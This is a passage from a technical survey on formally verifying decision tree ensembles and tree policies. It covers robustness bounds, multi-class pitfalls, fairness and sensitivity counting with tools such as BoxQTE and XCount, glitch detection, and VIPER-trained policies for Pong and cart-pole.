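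For larger problems, the method calculates a bound by merging trees in groups. It starts by adding the highest reachable score in each tree, which gives 1 for the high-debt applicants. It then merges trees A and C into a list of compatible leaf pairs, with scores of 0, −2 and 1, which excludes the impossible pair with a score of 3. Adding the highest pair score, 1, to the −2 from B lowers the bound to −1, which proves the property. Merging A with B first would have left the bound at 1, because those two trees test different features and all their leaves are compatible.

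To find a robustness radius, the method repeats this calculation for ten different distances and keeps the largest one for which the bound rules out a change of class. The result is a lower bound, so the true radius may be larger. These 2019 measurements compare it with exact MILP solutions:

| Dataset | Trees × depth | Features | Exact MILP, per example | Clique bound, per example | Bound as share of exact radius |
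|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 × 5 | 8 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 0.86 |
| Web spam | 100 × 8 | 254 | 47 s | 0.40 s | 0.66 |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 1,000 × 4 | 784 | 23 s | 0.59 s | 0.81 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 300 × 8 | 28 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 0.79 |

The number of trees is a poor guide to difficulty. The digit model has more than three times as many trees as the particle-physics model, but the MILP solver took 23 seconds on the digit model and 68 minutes on the particle-physics model. A common shortcut, letting the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, helped little with the particle-physics model. It took 50 minutes and certified a radius of 0.00035, while the exact radius averaged 0.0028 and the clique method certified 0.0022.

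The lists of compatible leaves can grow very quickly as the groups get larger. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* criticizes the method for often running out of time or memory after a few merges, and for using most of its computation on merges that don't improve the bound. The method also provides no counterexample if it stops early.

### Searching for the best total first

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* introduces a tool called Veritas, which builds combinations one leaf at a time. Its input is an ensemble with constraints on the allowed inputs, and it looks for the highest possible total. At each step, it extends the partial combination that still looks most promising. The score of a partial combination s with leaves from the first m of M trees is

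$$f(s) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i}_{\text{leaves chosen so far}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{M} \max\{\,v : \text{leaf of tree } i \text{ compatible with } s\,\}}_{\text{best that the other trees could add}}.$$

The second sum never underestimates what the remaining trees can contribute, so the highest score among open partial combinations is an upper bound on the ensemble's total. For applicants with debt above 0.6, the search starts with a bound of 1. Choosing the "yes" leaf of A gives −1 − 2 + 1 = −2. Choosing the "no" leaf rules out the positive leaf of C and gives 2 − 2 − 1 = −1. After this single step, the bound is the larger of these scores, −1, which proves the property before the search has completed any combination.

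Veritas gets a lower bound by giving the second sum less weight, for example half. The search then tends to extend nearly complete combinations first and soon finds a full one. The box for that combination contains real inputs with its total, so Veritas can return one as an example. Raising the weight step by step improves the result. If a user stops the search early, the highest possible total lies between the two bounds. The bounds decide a yes-or-no property whenever both are on the same side of the decision threshold.

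The 2020 experiments used ensembles of 25 to 500 trees with depths from 3 to 8, and 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets. Within 30 seconds and 4 gigabytes of memory, Veritas found the exact answer three to five times as often as the clique method. The gap between its bounds was at most half of the upper bound in more than 95% of cases on three of the datasets, and in 69% of cases on HIGGS. The clique method did so in only 3% to 11% of cases. Larger and deeper ensembles had wider gaps, so Veritas delays the exponential growth but does not prevent it.

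Veritas can also analyze a model's general behavior, because it requires only a total to maximize and a set of constraints. In one example, an ensemble of 100 trees predicted a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. Veritas found that adding "album", "video" and "remix" to "epic" and "challenge" raised the prediction by almost five orders of magnitude. Later sections cover its use for comparisons between two inputs and for tree policies.

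### Running times since 2025

Gerlach and colleagues (2025) timed the exact MILP method again, using the open-source solver SCIP on a single processor core. They tested random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. Running time grew exponentially, or as a high power, with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees made verification between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

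Gerlach and colleagues also compared eight training methods on six datasets. Verifying a model on the test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and boosted ensembles were roughly ten times faster to verify than random forests. The best number and depth of trees differed between training methods, so the difference in speed may partly reflect model size, though Gerlach and colleagues think that size alone doesn't explain it.

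Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, report results on larger models. They search for glitches, places where a small steady increase in one feature makes the output jump back and forth, and prove that this problem is also NP-complete. Using MILP and SMT solvers, their tool handled most cases with up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of features within about an hour and a half. That time doesn't indicate how long a robustness check takes, because a glitch search covers all inputs at once, while a robustness check covers only inputs near one example and has to be repeated for the next.

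Chandra and colleagues also compared robustness violations with the training data. They ran the clique method's software on a published classifier and found 258 violations around 2,200 test examples. For 35 of these, nearby training examples had different labels, so a change of output was to be expected. For 137, all nearby training examples had the same label, which makes a model error more likely. The other 86 had no nearby training examples to compare. A counterexample proves only that the output changes, so further evidence is needed to decide whether the change is an error.

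### More than two classes

An ensemble with several classes usually has a separate group of trees for each class and outputs the class with the highest total. Most verifiers handle only two classes, so they compare the original class with one rival at a time. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, for example, finds the radius within which a given rival cannot overtake the original class, repeats this for every rival and takes the smallest radius.

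Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, show that applying such comparisons naively can give wrong results in certain situations. A loan model with a third option, referring the applicant to a clerk, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose these are the only totals that an applicant can get by changing income:

| Drop in income | Approve | Refer | Deny | Output |
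|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | refer |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | deny |

Comparing only "deny" and "approve" shows "deny" ahead after a drop of 2. But the applicant isn't denied at that point, because "refer" has the highest total. The smallest drop that leads to a denial is 8. The comparison correctly rules out a denial for any drop of less than 2, but its counterexample is false.

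The comparisons give the right answer if the question is only whether the approval can change to anything else, because the output changes as soon as any rival overtakes "approve", whichever class comes first. Checking whether the total for "approve" stays above zero would be a worse mistake. That total is still 2 when the output changes to "refer", so the check would certify an approval that isn't robust.

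The digit experiment with Veritas compared the original digit only with a randomly chosen target digit. Its distances therefore show how close an input can be for the target to overtake the original, which may be closer than the model needs to output the target. A MILP encoding can capture that output condition exactly by requiring the target to beat every other class, with one constraint for each. These constraints don't fit a search that maximizes a single total. Devos and colleagues instead propose a heuristic search designed for several classes, which gives approximate answers.

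### Training ensembles that are easy to check

Training a model to be robust doesn't necessarily make its robustness easy to prove. The hardened digit model of Kantchelian and colleagues resisted changes to a few pixels better than the original, but it was the one the solver couldn't finish checking in a day. In experiments by Gerlach and colleagues, a robust training method called Groot kept the accuracy of random forests on fraud data at 77%, while the share of test examples that stayed correctly classified under every allowed change rose from 10% to 76%. Forests trained this way typically took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train.

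Calzavara and colleagues make ease of verification a goal of training. They use ensembles in which the trees vote, and require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be far apart. If k is the largest allowed change, any two such thresholds v and v′ must satisfy

$$|v - v'| > 2k.$$

They call such an ensemble large-spread. In the loan ensemble, A tests income at 30 and C tests it at 25. If income can change by up to 3, an applicant with an income of 28 can cross either threshold but not both, since one requires a rise and the other a fall. A checker that considered each tree separately would wrongly allow both scores to change together. If income can change by only 2, no applicant is close enough to both thresholds to be able to cross either one.

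In a large-spread ensemble, changes that flip different trees always involve different features, so they never conflict. The checker can then proceed in a few steps:

1. For each tree that votes for the correct class, find the smallest change that flips its vote, using the method for single trees.
2. Sort these changes by size.
3. Combine the smallest ones until the majority would flip.
4. Check whether the combined change is within the limit k.

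Verification takes time on the order of $N + m \log m$, where $N$ is the total number of nodes and $m$ is the number of trees. The condition removes the conflict between trees that test the same feature at nearby thresholds, which is what makes the problem NP-hard.

Calzavara and colleagues obtain such ensembles by training an ordinary ensemble and then pruning it until the thresholds are far enough apart. In tests on four public datasets, verification took seconds. The pruned ensembles were more robust than ordinary ones but less accurate on unchanged data, a loss the researchers consider acceptable.

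The loss of accuracy in an application depends on k and the number of features. If features range from 0 to 1 and k is 0.05, at most ten trees can test the same feature. With three features, as in the loan data, an ensemble could have at most 30 trees that test anything. If k is 0.01, the limit per feature rises to 50 trees. Protecting against larger changes therefore requires a less detailed model, especially when the data has few features. Part of the gain in robustness may also come from having fewer thresholds to cross. Calzavara and colleagues point out that a classifier with the same output for every input is perfectly stable but useless.

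*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the approach to boosted ensembles, whose trees contribute scores instead of equal votes. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, verification still takes polynomial time, because the checker can find the worst reachable score in each tree and add them up. For other common distances, it remains NP-hard even with large spread. The changes needed to flip different trees count toward one shared limit, and the trees contribute different scores, so choosing which trees to flip is again a knapsack problem. With equal votes, it is always best to flip the trees that need the smallest changes first.

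## Comparing two inputs and counting violations

Monotonicity, sensitivity and individual fairness each compare a model's outputs on two inputs, and either input can be any possible applicant. One can compare the leaves of a single tree in pairs, but an ensemble usually has far too many combinations of leaves for this, so a solver has to search for both inputs at once.

### Sensitivity and individual fairness

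*Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* (Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) calls an ensemble sensitive to a set of features F if two inputs that agree on every feature outside F can get different classes. If F contains only age, verification checks whether changing anyone's age alone could change their decision. Monotonicity adds a direction, so a violation requires the second input to have a higher value of the feature and a worse output.

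If F contains protected attributes such as sex or race, a model that isn't sensitive to F meets one standard of individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar decisions. Ahmad and colleagues note that fairness has many competing definitions.

Plain sensitivity treats all changes of class alike. In a two-tree example by Ahmad and colleagues, changing one feature moves the total score from −1.1 to 0.7, and changing another moves it from 10.1 to −9.9. Both changes flip the class, but only the second turns a near-certain "yes" into a near-certain "no". Boosted classifiers convert a score s into a confidence with the function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, so Ahmad and colleagues add a parameter p and require

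$$\sigma(s(x)) \ge 0.5 + p \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(s(x')) \le 0.5 - p.$$

The first pair of scores corresponds to confidences of about 0.25 and 0.67, so it counts as a violation only for p up to about 0.17. The second pair counts as one for almost any p below 0.5.

*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* uses a definition that also compares people who are similar but not otherwise identical. The two inputs must differ in a protected attribute, and every other feature i may differ by up to a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$. The model violates fairness if it assigns the two inputs different classes and its confidence in the first input's class exceeds a threshold κ. Without κ, almost no model with a tolerance on income could pass, because a man and a woman whose incomes fall just either side of a cutoff would count as a violation even if the model ignores sex.

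### Two copies of the model in one formula

A solver handles these properties with two copies of the model in one formula, one for each input, and constraints that link the copies. The ensemble of three one-test trees from the previous section gives a small example. With $p_{30}$, $p_{25}$ and q as the 0-or-1 variables for "income ≤ 30", "income ≤ 25" and "debt ≤ 0.6", an applicant's total score is

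$$s = -1 - 3p_{30} + 2p_{25} + 3q.$$

The second copy uses the variables $p'_{30}$, $p'_{25}$ and $q'$. To look for a violation of monotonicity in income, one requires equal debt and a higher income in the second copy, along with approval in the first and denial in the second:

$$q' = q,\quad p'_{30} \le p_{30},\quad p'_{25} \le p_{25},\quad s > 0,\quad s' \le 0.$$

Each copy also keeps its own constraint that if "income ≤ 25" is true, "income ≤ 30" is true. The solver finds a solution in which the first applicant passes all three tests and the second fails only "income ≤ 25". If both applicants have a debt of 0.5, an income of 24 gives a score of 1 and an income of 28 gives −1. The ensemble therefore approves the poorer applicant and denies the richer one, although the single loan tree is monotone in income.

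The second copy doesn't have to double the formula, because only trees that test a feature allowed to differ need separate leaf variables. Tree B tests only debt, so it gives both applicants the same score and needs only one set of variables. The search adds more work than the extra variables do. In a robustness check, the known input rules out many leaves before the solver starts, whereas a check over all pairs has no fixed input. If the ensemble has N possible combinations of leaves, there are up to N² pairs of combinations.

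Veritas, the best-first search tool from the previous section, can also compare two inputs, but Ahmad and colleagues point out that its answers are approximate.

### Why one sensitive feature is already hard

Ahmad and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when only one feature may change and the trees have depth 3. Like the earlier hardness proof for ensembles, theirs translates a 3-SAT formula into one tree per clause. If the formula has m clauses, they add one more that consists only of a new variable v. Each tree outputs 1/(m+1) if its clause is true and −1 if it is false.

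If v is false, its tree outputs −1 and the other m trees can add at most m/(m+1), so the total is negative. If v is true, the total is positive exactly when all the original clauses are true. Changing v alone can therefore flip the class only if some assignment satisfies the original formula, so a fast sensitivity check would solve 3-SAT.

Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, show that this result holds even when each tree has a single test. The highest total of such an ensemble is easy to find, but a sensitive pair needs a total so close to the decision threshold that changing the sensitive feature moves it across. The other features' contributions must therefore add up to a number in a narrow range, and choosing values that achieve this resembles the subset-sum problem, another standard NP-hard problem.

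For the search, Ahmad and colleagues translate the ensemble into pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over 0-or-1 variables. Solvers for these constraints combine the logical reasoning of SAT solvers with simple arithmetic. The method lets users trade precision for speed, and in the researchers' experiments on boosted ensembles it was about ten times faster than the best public tools. Varshney and colleagues return to MILP with an improved encoding that also handles more than two classes, and they report results for ensembles of up to 800 trees of depth 8.

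### Glitches

The three-tree ensemble has a further oddity. With debt of 0.5, it approves at an income of 25, denies at 28 and approves again at 31. Chandra and colleagues call such an oscillation a glitch. Their definition takes three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature i, in increasing order. The output must either fall and then rise, or rise and then fall. The three inputs form an α-glitch if

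$$\frac{\min\{\,|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\; |f(x)-f(x^+)|\,\}}{x_i^+ - x_i^-} \;\ge\; \alpha.$$

The magnitude of a glitch is the largest α for which this holds. In the example, the scores are 1, −1 and 2, so the smaller jump is 2. The incomes span 6, so the magnitude is 2/6, or about 0.33. A monotone model has no glitches because its output never changes direction.

A glitch needs two thresholds on the same feature, one on each side of the middle input. A single tree that tests income twice on one path can oscillate in this way, although Chandra and colleagues state that the thresholds must come from different trees.

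One example is a boosted ensemble that predicts from cell images whether a breast lump is malignant. More concave points on the cell outlines usually indicate a higher risk. But with the other features fixed at one particular setting, slightly increasing the number of concave points makes the predicted risk drop sharply and then jump back up. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

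Chandra and colleagues use three copies of the model to find glitches anywhere in the input space. Their encoding covers only oscillations that change the class. With the extra copy, the MILP solver Gurobi was much faster than the SMT solver Z3. For one model with eight features, Gurobi took 0.8 seconds per feature and Z3 took 19 minutes. On 10 of the 15 models, Z3 did not finish for any feature within the 5,000-second limit.

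All 15 models had a glitch in at least one feature. The share of features affected ranged from one in eight to all of them, and was more than half in most models. However, these searches scaled features to between 0 and 1 and used an α of only 0.001. With so small an α, a class that changes and changes back across the whole range of a feature can count as a glitch, even though the definition is meant to capture sudden oscillations. The largest glitch found in each model had a magnitude between 0.001 and 2.66, usually near 0.1.

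Glitches were much rarer close to real data. Chandra and colleagues found 34 glitches around the 2,200 test examples where the earlier robustness check had found 258 violations. They found none in three of the ten models they searched this way.

### From one violation to a share of inputs

A model fails a yes-or-no check if a single pair of inputs violates the property, even if no loan applicant will ever resemble that pair. *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* reports that existing methods often return pairs far from the training data, so it constrains the search to pairs near that data. This makes the counterexamples more realistic, but a lender still can't tell from one pair whether the problem affects one applicant in ten or one in a million.

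*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* measures the share of the input space that is free of violations. Its tool, BoxQTE, goes through the combinations of leaves whose confidence exceeds κ, each of which covers a box of inputs. For each combination, an SMT solver finds all combinations with the opposite class that a permitted change to the input can reach. BoxQTE then computes the part of the original box from which each change is possible and adds up the volume, counting overlaps once.

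The calculation gives guaranteed bounds from the start. Let V be the volume of the whole input space and $V_{\text{low}}$ the volume already known to have low confidence. Let $V_{\text{done}}$ be the volume of the confident boxes examined so far, and $V_{\text{bad}}$ the part of it with violations. Then

$$\frac{V_{\text{done}} - V_{\text{bad}}}{V - V_{\text{low}}} \;\le\; \text{fair share} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{V_{\text{bad}}}{V - V_{\text{low}}}.$$

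The lower bound treats everything unexamined as unfair, and the upper bound treats it as fair.

In the loan tree example, age is the protected attribute, there is no tolerance or confidence threshold, income ranges from 0 to 100, and debt ranges from 0 to 1. BoxQTE examines large boxes first. L4 covers 42% of the space, L6 covers 28% and L3 covers 18%, and changing age cannot alter the decision in any of them. After BoxQTE examines these three boxes, the fair share must lie between 88% and 100%. L1 and L2 fill the remaining 12%, and everyone in them would get the other decision at some other age, so both bounds end at 88%.

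The experiments used boosted ensembles of 50 trees with depth 3, trained on five datasets common in fairness research. Earlier methods for neural networks divide the input space into regions, use a verifier to check each region for violations, and split the regions that contain any. These methods provide only a lower bound. The researchers adapted this approach to trees in three variants. With a limit of ten minutes per problem, BoxQTE found the exact share in all 25 problems, taking 131 seconds on average. The three variants solved 5, 6 and 9 problems. No variant finished any of the 15 problems that allowed a tolerance of 10% of each numeric feature's range.

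Some of the exact results, with no tolerance and no confidence threshold, show how much a yes-or-no answer hides:

| Dataset | Attribute | Share of inputs with a violation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | age | 8.17% | 102 s |
| German credit | gender | 2.19% | 31 s |
| COMPAS | gender | 1.46% | 34 s |
| Adult income | age | 0.36% | 26 s |
| German credit | age | 0.04% | 27 s |
| Adult income | race | 0% | under 0.1 s |

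The first five models would all fail a yes-or-no check, although their violation shares differ by a factor of 200. The same calculation locates the violations, so a developer can draw as many examples as needed. For age in the German credit data, BoxQTE took 32 seconds to quantify the violations and sample almost a million of them. The best of four testing tools, which search without access to the trees, found 1,930 violations in an hour.

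The number of box pairs still grows steeply with ensemble size, and 50 trees of depth 3 is small compared with the 800 trees of depth 8 that the MILP method for single violations can handle.

### Counting cells with XCount

Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, count cells instead of measuring volume. A cell is again a combination of intervals between thresholds, one interval per feature. Their tool, XCount, counts a cell as sensitive if it has a partner that meets three conditions:

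- The two cells have the same intervals for all non-sensitive features.
- At most d threshold tests give different results in the two cells.
- The two scores differ by more than a chosen gap G.

In the loan tree, the three income intervals and three debt intervals form nine combinations. If approval scores 1, denial scores 0 and the gap is 0.5, age matters in two of them:

| | Debt ≤ 0.4 | 0.4 < debt ≤ 0.6 | Debt > 0.6 |
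|---|---|---|---|
| Income ≤ 25 | depends on age | deny | deny |
| 25 < income ≤ 30 | depends on age | deny | deny |
| Income > 30 | approve | approve | deny |

XCount also divides cells by the sensitive feature, so it would count both age intervals in each of these two combinations. That is 4 of the tree's 18 cells, the same share of two ninths.

The second and third conditions are easy to misread. A gap in score doesn't necessarily change the decision. In the three-tree ensemble, applicants with debt above 0.6 score −2, −4 or −1 depending on income. With a gap of 1.5 and income as the sensitive feature, all three cells count as sensitive, although the lender denies all of these applicants. The effect of the limit d depends on how many thresholds the model has. If the trees test age at 40 different values, d = 1 compares only neighboring age intervals. A score that falls a little at each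 threshold could then differ greatly between a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old without any cell counting as sensitive.

XCount represents scores with algebraic decision diagrams. Such a diagram resembles a decision tree over yes-or-no tests, but it applies the tests in a fixed order and merges identical branches. A program can add or subtract two diagrams directly and count the inputs that lead to a given result. Building one diagram for a whole ensemble soon exhausts the memory, so XCount breaks the problem up:

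1. List all pairs of intervals for the sensitive features that differ in at most d tests.
2. For each pair, fix the first interval in one copy of the trees and the second in another, and remove the branches that have become unreachable.
3. Subtract the two versions of each tree, then add up the differences.
4. Find the cells where the total difference exceeds G.
5. Merge the results for all pairs, counting each cell once.

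Subtracting before adding keeps the diagrams small, because any tree that doesn't test the sensitive feature cancels out. XCount solved 345 of 509 problems from the Adult income data within the time limit, but only 197 when it added the trees first and then subtracted.

The merging step is difficult because one cell can have several partners and so appear in several results. XCount keeps a random sample of the cells found so far. For each new result, it removes from the sample every cell that the result contains, then samples the result's cells at the current rate r. Each cell's place in the final sample therefore depends only on the last result that contains it. Whenever the sample grows too large, XCount discards each cell with probability one half and halves r. The estimate is the final sample size divided by r.

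If C is the true count and Ĉ the estimate, Naik and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,C \le \hat{C} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,C\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here ε is the permitted relative error and δ the permitted risk of exceeding it. Both were 0.1 in the experiments. The paper's formula then gives a sample size of at most about 6,600 cells, however many are sensitive. Suppose a regulator allows sensitivity in at most 1% of cells and XCount's estimate is 0.8%. With at least 90% confidence, the true share is at most 0.8% / 0.9, or about 0.89%, so the model passes.

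Naik and colleagues tested XCount on 3,194 problems from ten datasets, using ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. Each run had half an hour and 4 gigabytes of memory. They compared it with two general programs for counting the solutions of logical formulas, and with the single large diagram:

| Method | Type of count | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCount | approximate | 1,552 | 49% |
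| Ganak | exact | 721 | 23% |
| ApproxMC | approximate | 579 | 18% |
| Single diagram | exact | 153 | 5% |

Where Ganak found the exact count, 99% of XCount's estimates were within 10% of it. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems for ensembles with more than 400 distinct tests.

### Cells, volume and real applicants

Age affects the decision in 22% of the loan tree's cells and 12% of the volume, but neither figure is the share of applicants whose decision depends on age. As with approvals, removing the dead test n5 changes the share of cells. Age then matters in one of six combinations of income and debt instead of two of nine.

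Naik and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the input space at the thresholds of all the models they compare. They trained ensembles on the Adult income data with increasingly strong regularization, a penalty that discourages complex trees. The number of sensitive cells tended to fall as the penalty rose, while accuracy stayed at about 86%. The common grid makes these counts comparable, but a cell containing thousands of people still counts the same as an empty one.

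Volume depends on the range chosen for each feature, though not on the tree's structure. If income ranges from 0 to 1,000 instead of 0 to 100, the affected share of the loan tree's input space falls from 12% to 1.2%. Volume also treats all combinations of values as equally likely, including impossible ones. For example, the Adult income data records both sex and family role, so changing only the sex of a husband produces a woman listed as a husband, and a violation involving that input affects no real person.

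Calculating the share of applicants affected requires weighting each region by the number of applicants in it. If 350 of 1,000 past applicants had an income of at most 30 and debt of at most 0.4, age could change the decision for 35% of applicants, about three times the region's share of volume. With one protected feature and exact comparisons, this calculation doesn't require a solver. A program can keep each applicant's other features fixed and run the model once for each interval of the protected feature. With 40 age thresholds and 1,000 applicants, this takes 41,000 runs, which finish in seconds. Allowing a tolerance on the other features makes the check harder, because each applicant then needs a search like the one for robustness.

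Even if a random sample of 1,000 applicants includes nobody with a violation, the true share of such applicants could be about 0.3%. BoxQTE's bounds would also work with probabilities instead of volumes, given a model of how applicants are distributed. That model has to describe the features jointly, since people with low incomes may also tend to have more debt. It also has to describe future applicants. If the lender begins advertising to students, more applicants may fall into L1 and L2, which would raise the share affected by age even though the tree is the same.

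## Producing a policy in the form of a tree

A lender can train a tree on past applicants because the records show who repaid, but nobody has records of the right paddle movement for every position of the ball in Pong. The value of an action also depends on what happens afterwards. In the earlier example of the returning customer, a loan that earns money this year may leave the customer with too much debt next year.

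The usual model for problems that require a sequence of actions is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy's return is the total reward it collects. Several methods produce trees with a high return, and they differ in how much one knows about the tree before checking it for safety.

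### Imitating a neural network

Neural networks are easier to train for these tasks than trees, so Bastani and colleagues first train a network and then fit a tree to its decisions. Simply recording the network's play and training a tree on the recordings works poorly. The tree makes small mistakes, which lead to states that the network never visited and for which the tree has no examples. An older method called DAgger fixes this by letting the tree play and labeling the states it reaches with the network's actions. The 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues, VIPER, also takes into account how much each decision matters:

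1. Let the current policy play several games and record the states it visits. In the first round, the network itself plays.
2. Label each state with the network's action and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the examples, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
4. Fit a new tree to this set with CART.

After the last round, VIPER tests the trees from all rounds and keeps the best one.

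The cost of a wrong action comes from the network's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. V(s) is the same quantity when the network also chooses the first action. The loss of a policy π in state s, and the weight that VIPER gives to the state, are

$$\ell(s,\pi) = V(s) - Q(s,\pi(s)), \qquad w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

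Suppose the lender's network predicts a future profit of 10 from approving a customer with debt of 0.3 and 9 from denying them. For a customer with debt of 0.6, it predicts a profit of 8 from denying and a loss of 12 from approving. The weights are the differences, 1 and 20, so the second customer is 20 times as likely to be drawn for the training set. A tree with few leaves will then tend to use them where errors lose the most money. With more than two actions, the weight can overstate the loss because it is calculated as if the tree chose the worst one. For networks that output only action probabilities and have no Q-function, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability instead.

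Bastani and colleagues prove that averaging this loss over the states that π itself visits, then multiplying by the number of steps T, gives exactly the return that π loses compared with the network. Counting disagreements with the network can be badly misleading. In their example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The largest reward is behind a side exit just before the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. A policy that always goes left matches the best policy in every step but one, yet it misses the exit and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

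The theoretical guarantee is for a version called Q-DAgger. Let J be the expected return with its sign reversed, so that lower is better, and let $\varepsilon_N$ be the average training loss over N rounds. With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies $\hat\pi$ very probably satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1),$$

where π* is the network and the last term is a remainder that stays small as T grows. The corresponding bound for DAgger has $uT\varepsilon_N$ in the middle, where u is the most that a single wrong action can cost. If one mistake can forfeit the rest of the game, u grows with T and the whole bound grows with T². Q-DAgger doesn't make this cost disappear. It moves the cost into the training loss, which a learner can keep low by getting the critical states right.

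This guarantee doesn't extend to VIPER's trees. The proof requires a learner with a convex loss, roughly one where gradual improvement always leads to the best solution, and fitting a decision tree isn't a convex problem. VIPER uses the same procedure as a heuristic, so the evidence for it is experimental.

### What the VIPER experiments found

The Pong experiment used positions and speeds extracted from the screen as features. The reward was the final difference in points, from −21 to 21. VIPER needed far smaller trees than DAgger for the same result:

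| Reward | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER needed a tree six times as large to gain the last point, so someone who has to read or check the policy might prefer a smaller tree that scores one point lower.

Tree size also affected verification time. Bastani and colleagues computed the robustness radius at five random states, which took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's perfect tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's. They then ran Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, at the same states. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of them and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The network that VIPER had imitated takes images as input, so Reluplex checked another network, trained separately on the extracted features. The times therefore compare two kinds of model rather than two versions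 of one policy, and they are also dated. In *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025) acknowledge tremendous progress in verifying neural networks but still consider networks hard to analyze.

A robustness radius doesn't establish whether the tree wins. Proving that it wins requires the rules by which the ball and paddle move, and these weren't available for the Atari game. Bastani and colleagues therefore built a toy version in which a ball bounces off the walls and a paddle guards the bottom edge. They wanted to prove that the ball never gets past the paddle, however long the game lasts.

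A formula covering only 40 steps, each with its own copy of the state, can be enough to verify a game of unlimited length, which would otherwise need an infinitely long formula. If a ball that starts anywhere in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, it isn't lost in the meantime, and the same argument applies again from its new position. Within each region where the tree's action and the type of bounce stay the same, the next state is a linear function of the current one, so the SMT solver Z3 can search for a starting state from which the ball doesn't return.

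VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and had played perfectly in 50 test games. Z3 still found a counterexample: when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. The researchers tried two separate repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region, and the other lengthened the paddle slightly, which changes the game instead of the policy. After either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

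The original network did not fail from the start position where the tree failed, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had faults of its own. A proof about an imitating tree does not apply to the network it imitates, even if the two agree in 99% of states, because the remaining 1% could include the states where the ball gets through.

The other proofs concern cart-pole, where a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A tree with a single test earned the perfect return while moving the cart to the right. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up from any start close to upright, but the proof covers only the first ten of the 200 steps needed for a perfect return. It also replaces the true equations of motion with a linear approximation, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

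Bastani and colleagues also wanted a stable controller, one that eventually brings the cart and pole to rest at the target. The tree and its teacher network both had a perfect return, since the reward required only that the pole not fall, but neither was stable. The researchers switched to another teacher, a classical control method with a stability guarantee near the target. This gave them the tree mentioned earlier, which has only one test and linear functions at its leaves.

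The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the system moves. An optimization program took 3.9 seconds to find one that works whenever all four state variables are within 0.03 of the target. This proof also relies on a degree-5 polynomial approximation.

VIPER also works on harder control problems, but the trees are larger. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and a return of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues report no safety proof for this tree. Later checks have found some VIPER-trained trees unsafe, so a high return doesn't show that a tree is safe.

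### Training a tree directly

A small tree that imitates a neural network's policy can perform badly because that policy may need a thousand leaves, even when a different policy that is almost as good needs only ten. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite earlier work that shows this problem. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error, can avoid it by training the tree itself.

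Trees are difficult to train with most reinforcement learning methods, which adjust numbers in small steps in the direction that improves the return. A threshold test gives no such direction, because moving the income threshold from 30 to 30.01 changes nothing for most applicants and flips the decision for a few.

One early approach, which includes fitted Q iteration, retrains a tree at every step instead of adjusting it gradually. Bastani and colleagues tried fitted Q iteration on cart-pole. After 200,000 practice runs it reached a return of 104, about half the return of VIPER's tree.

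In 2021, Nicholay Topin and colleagues modified the agent's decision problem so that any policy it learns is a decision tree. The agent can either act or first test whether a feature is above some threshold, and its choice may depend only on the test results so far. According to Andriushchenko and colleagues, this works much better than VIPER, especially for small trees.

SYMPOL, which Sascha Marton and colleagues presented in 2025, uses ordinary gradient-based training on trees with single-feature tests. The tree uses hard yes-or-no tests whenever it acts, and the algorithm treats each test as a smooth transition only when it calculates how to adjust the thresholds. Other methods train a smooth tree and round it to hard tests at the end, which can lower the return. SYMPOL does not need this step because the tree already uses hard tests when it collects rewards in training, and the same tree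 is used afterward.

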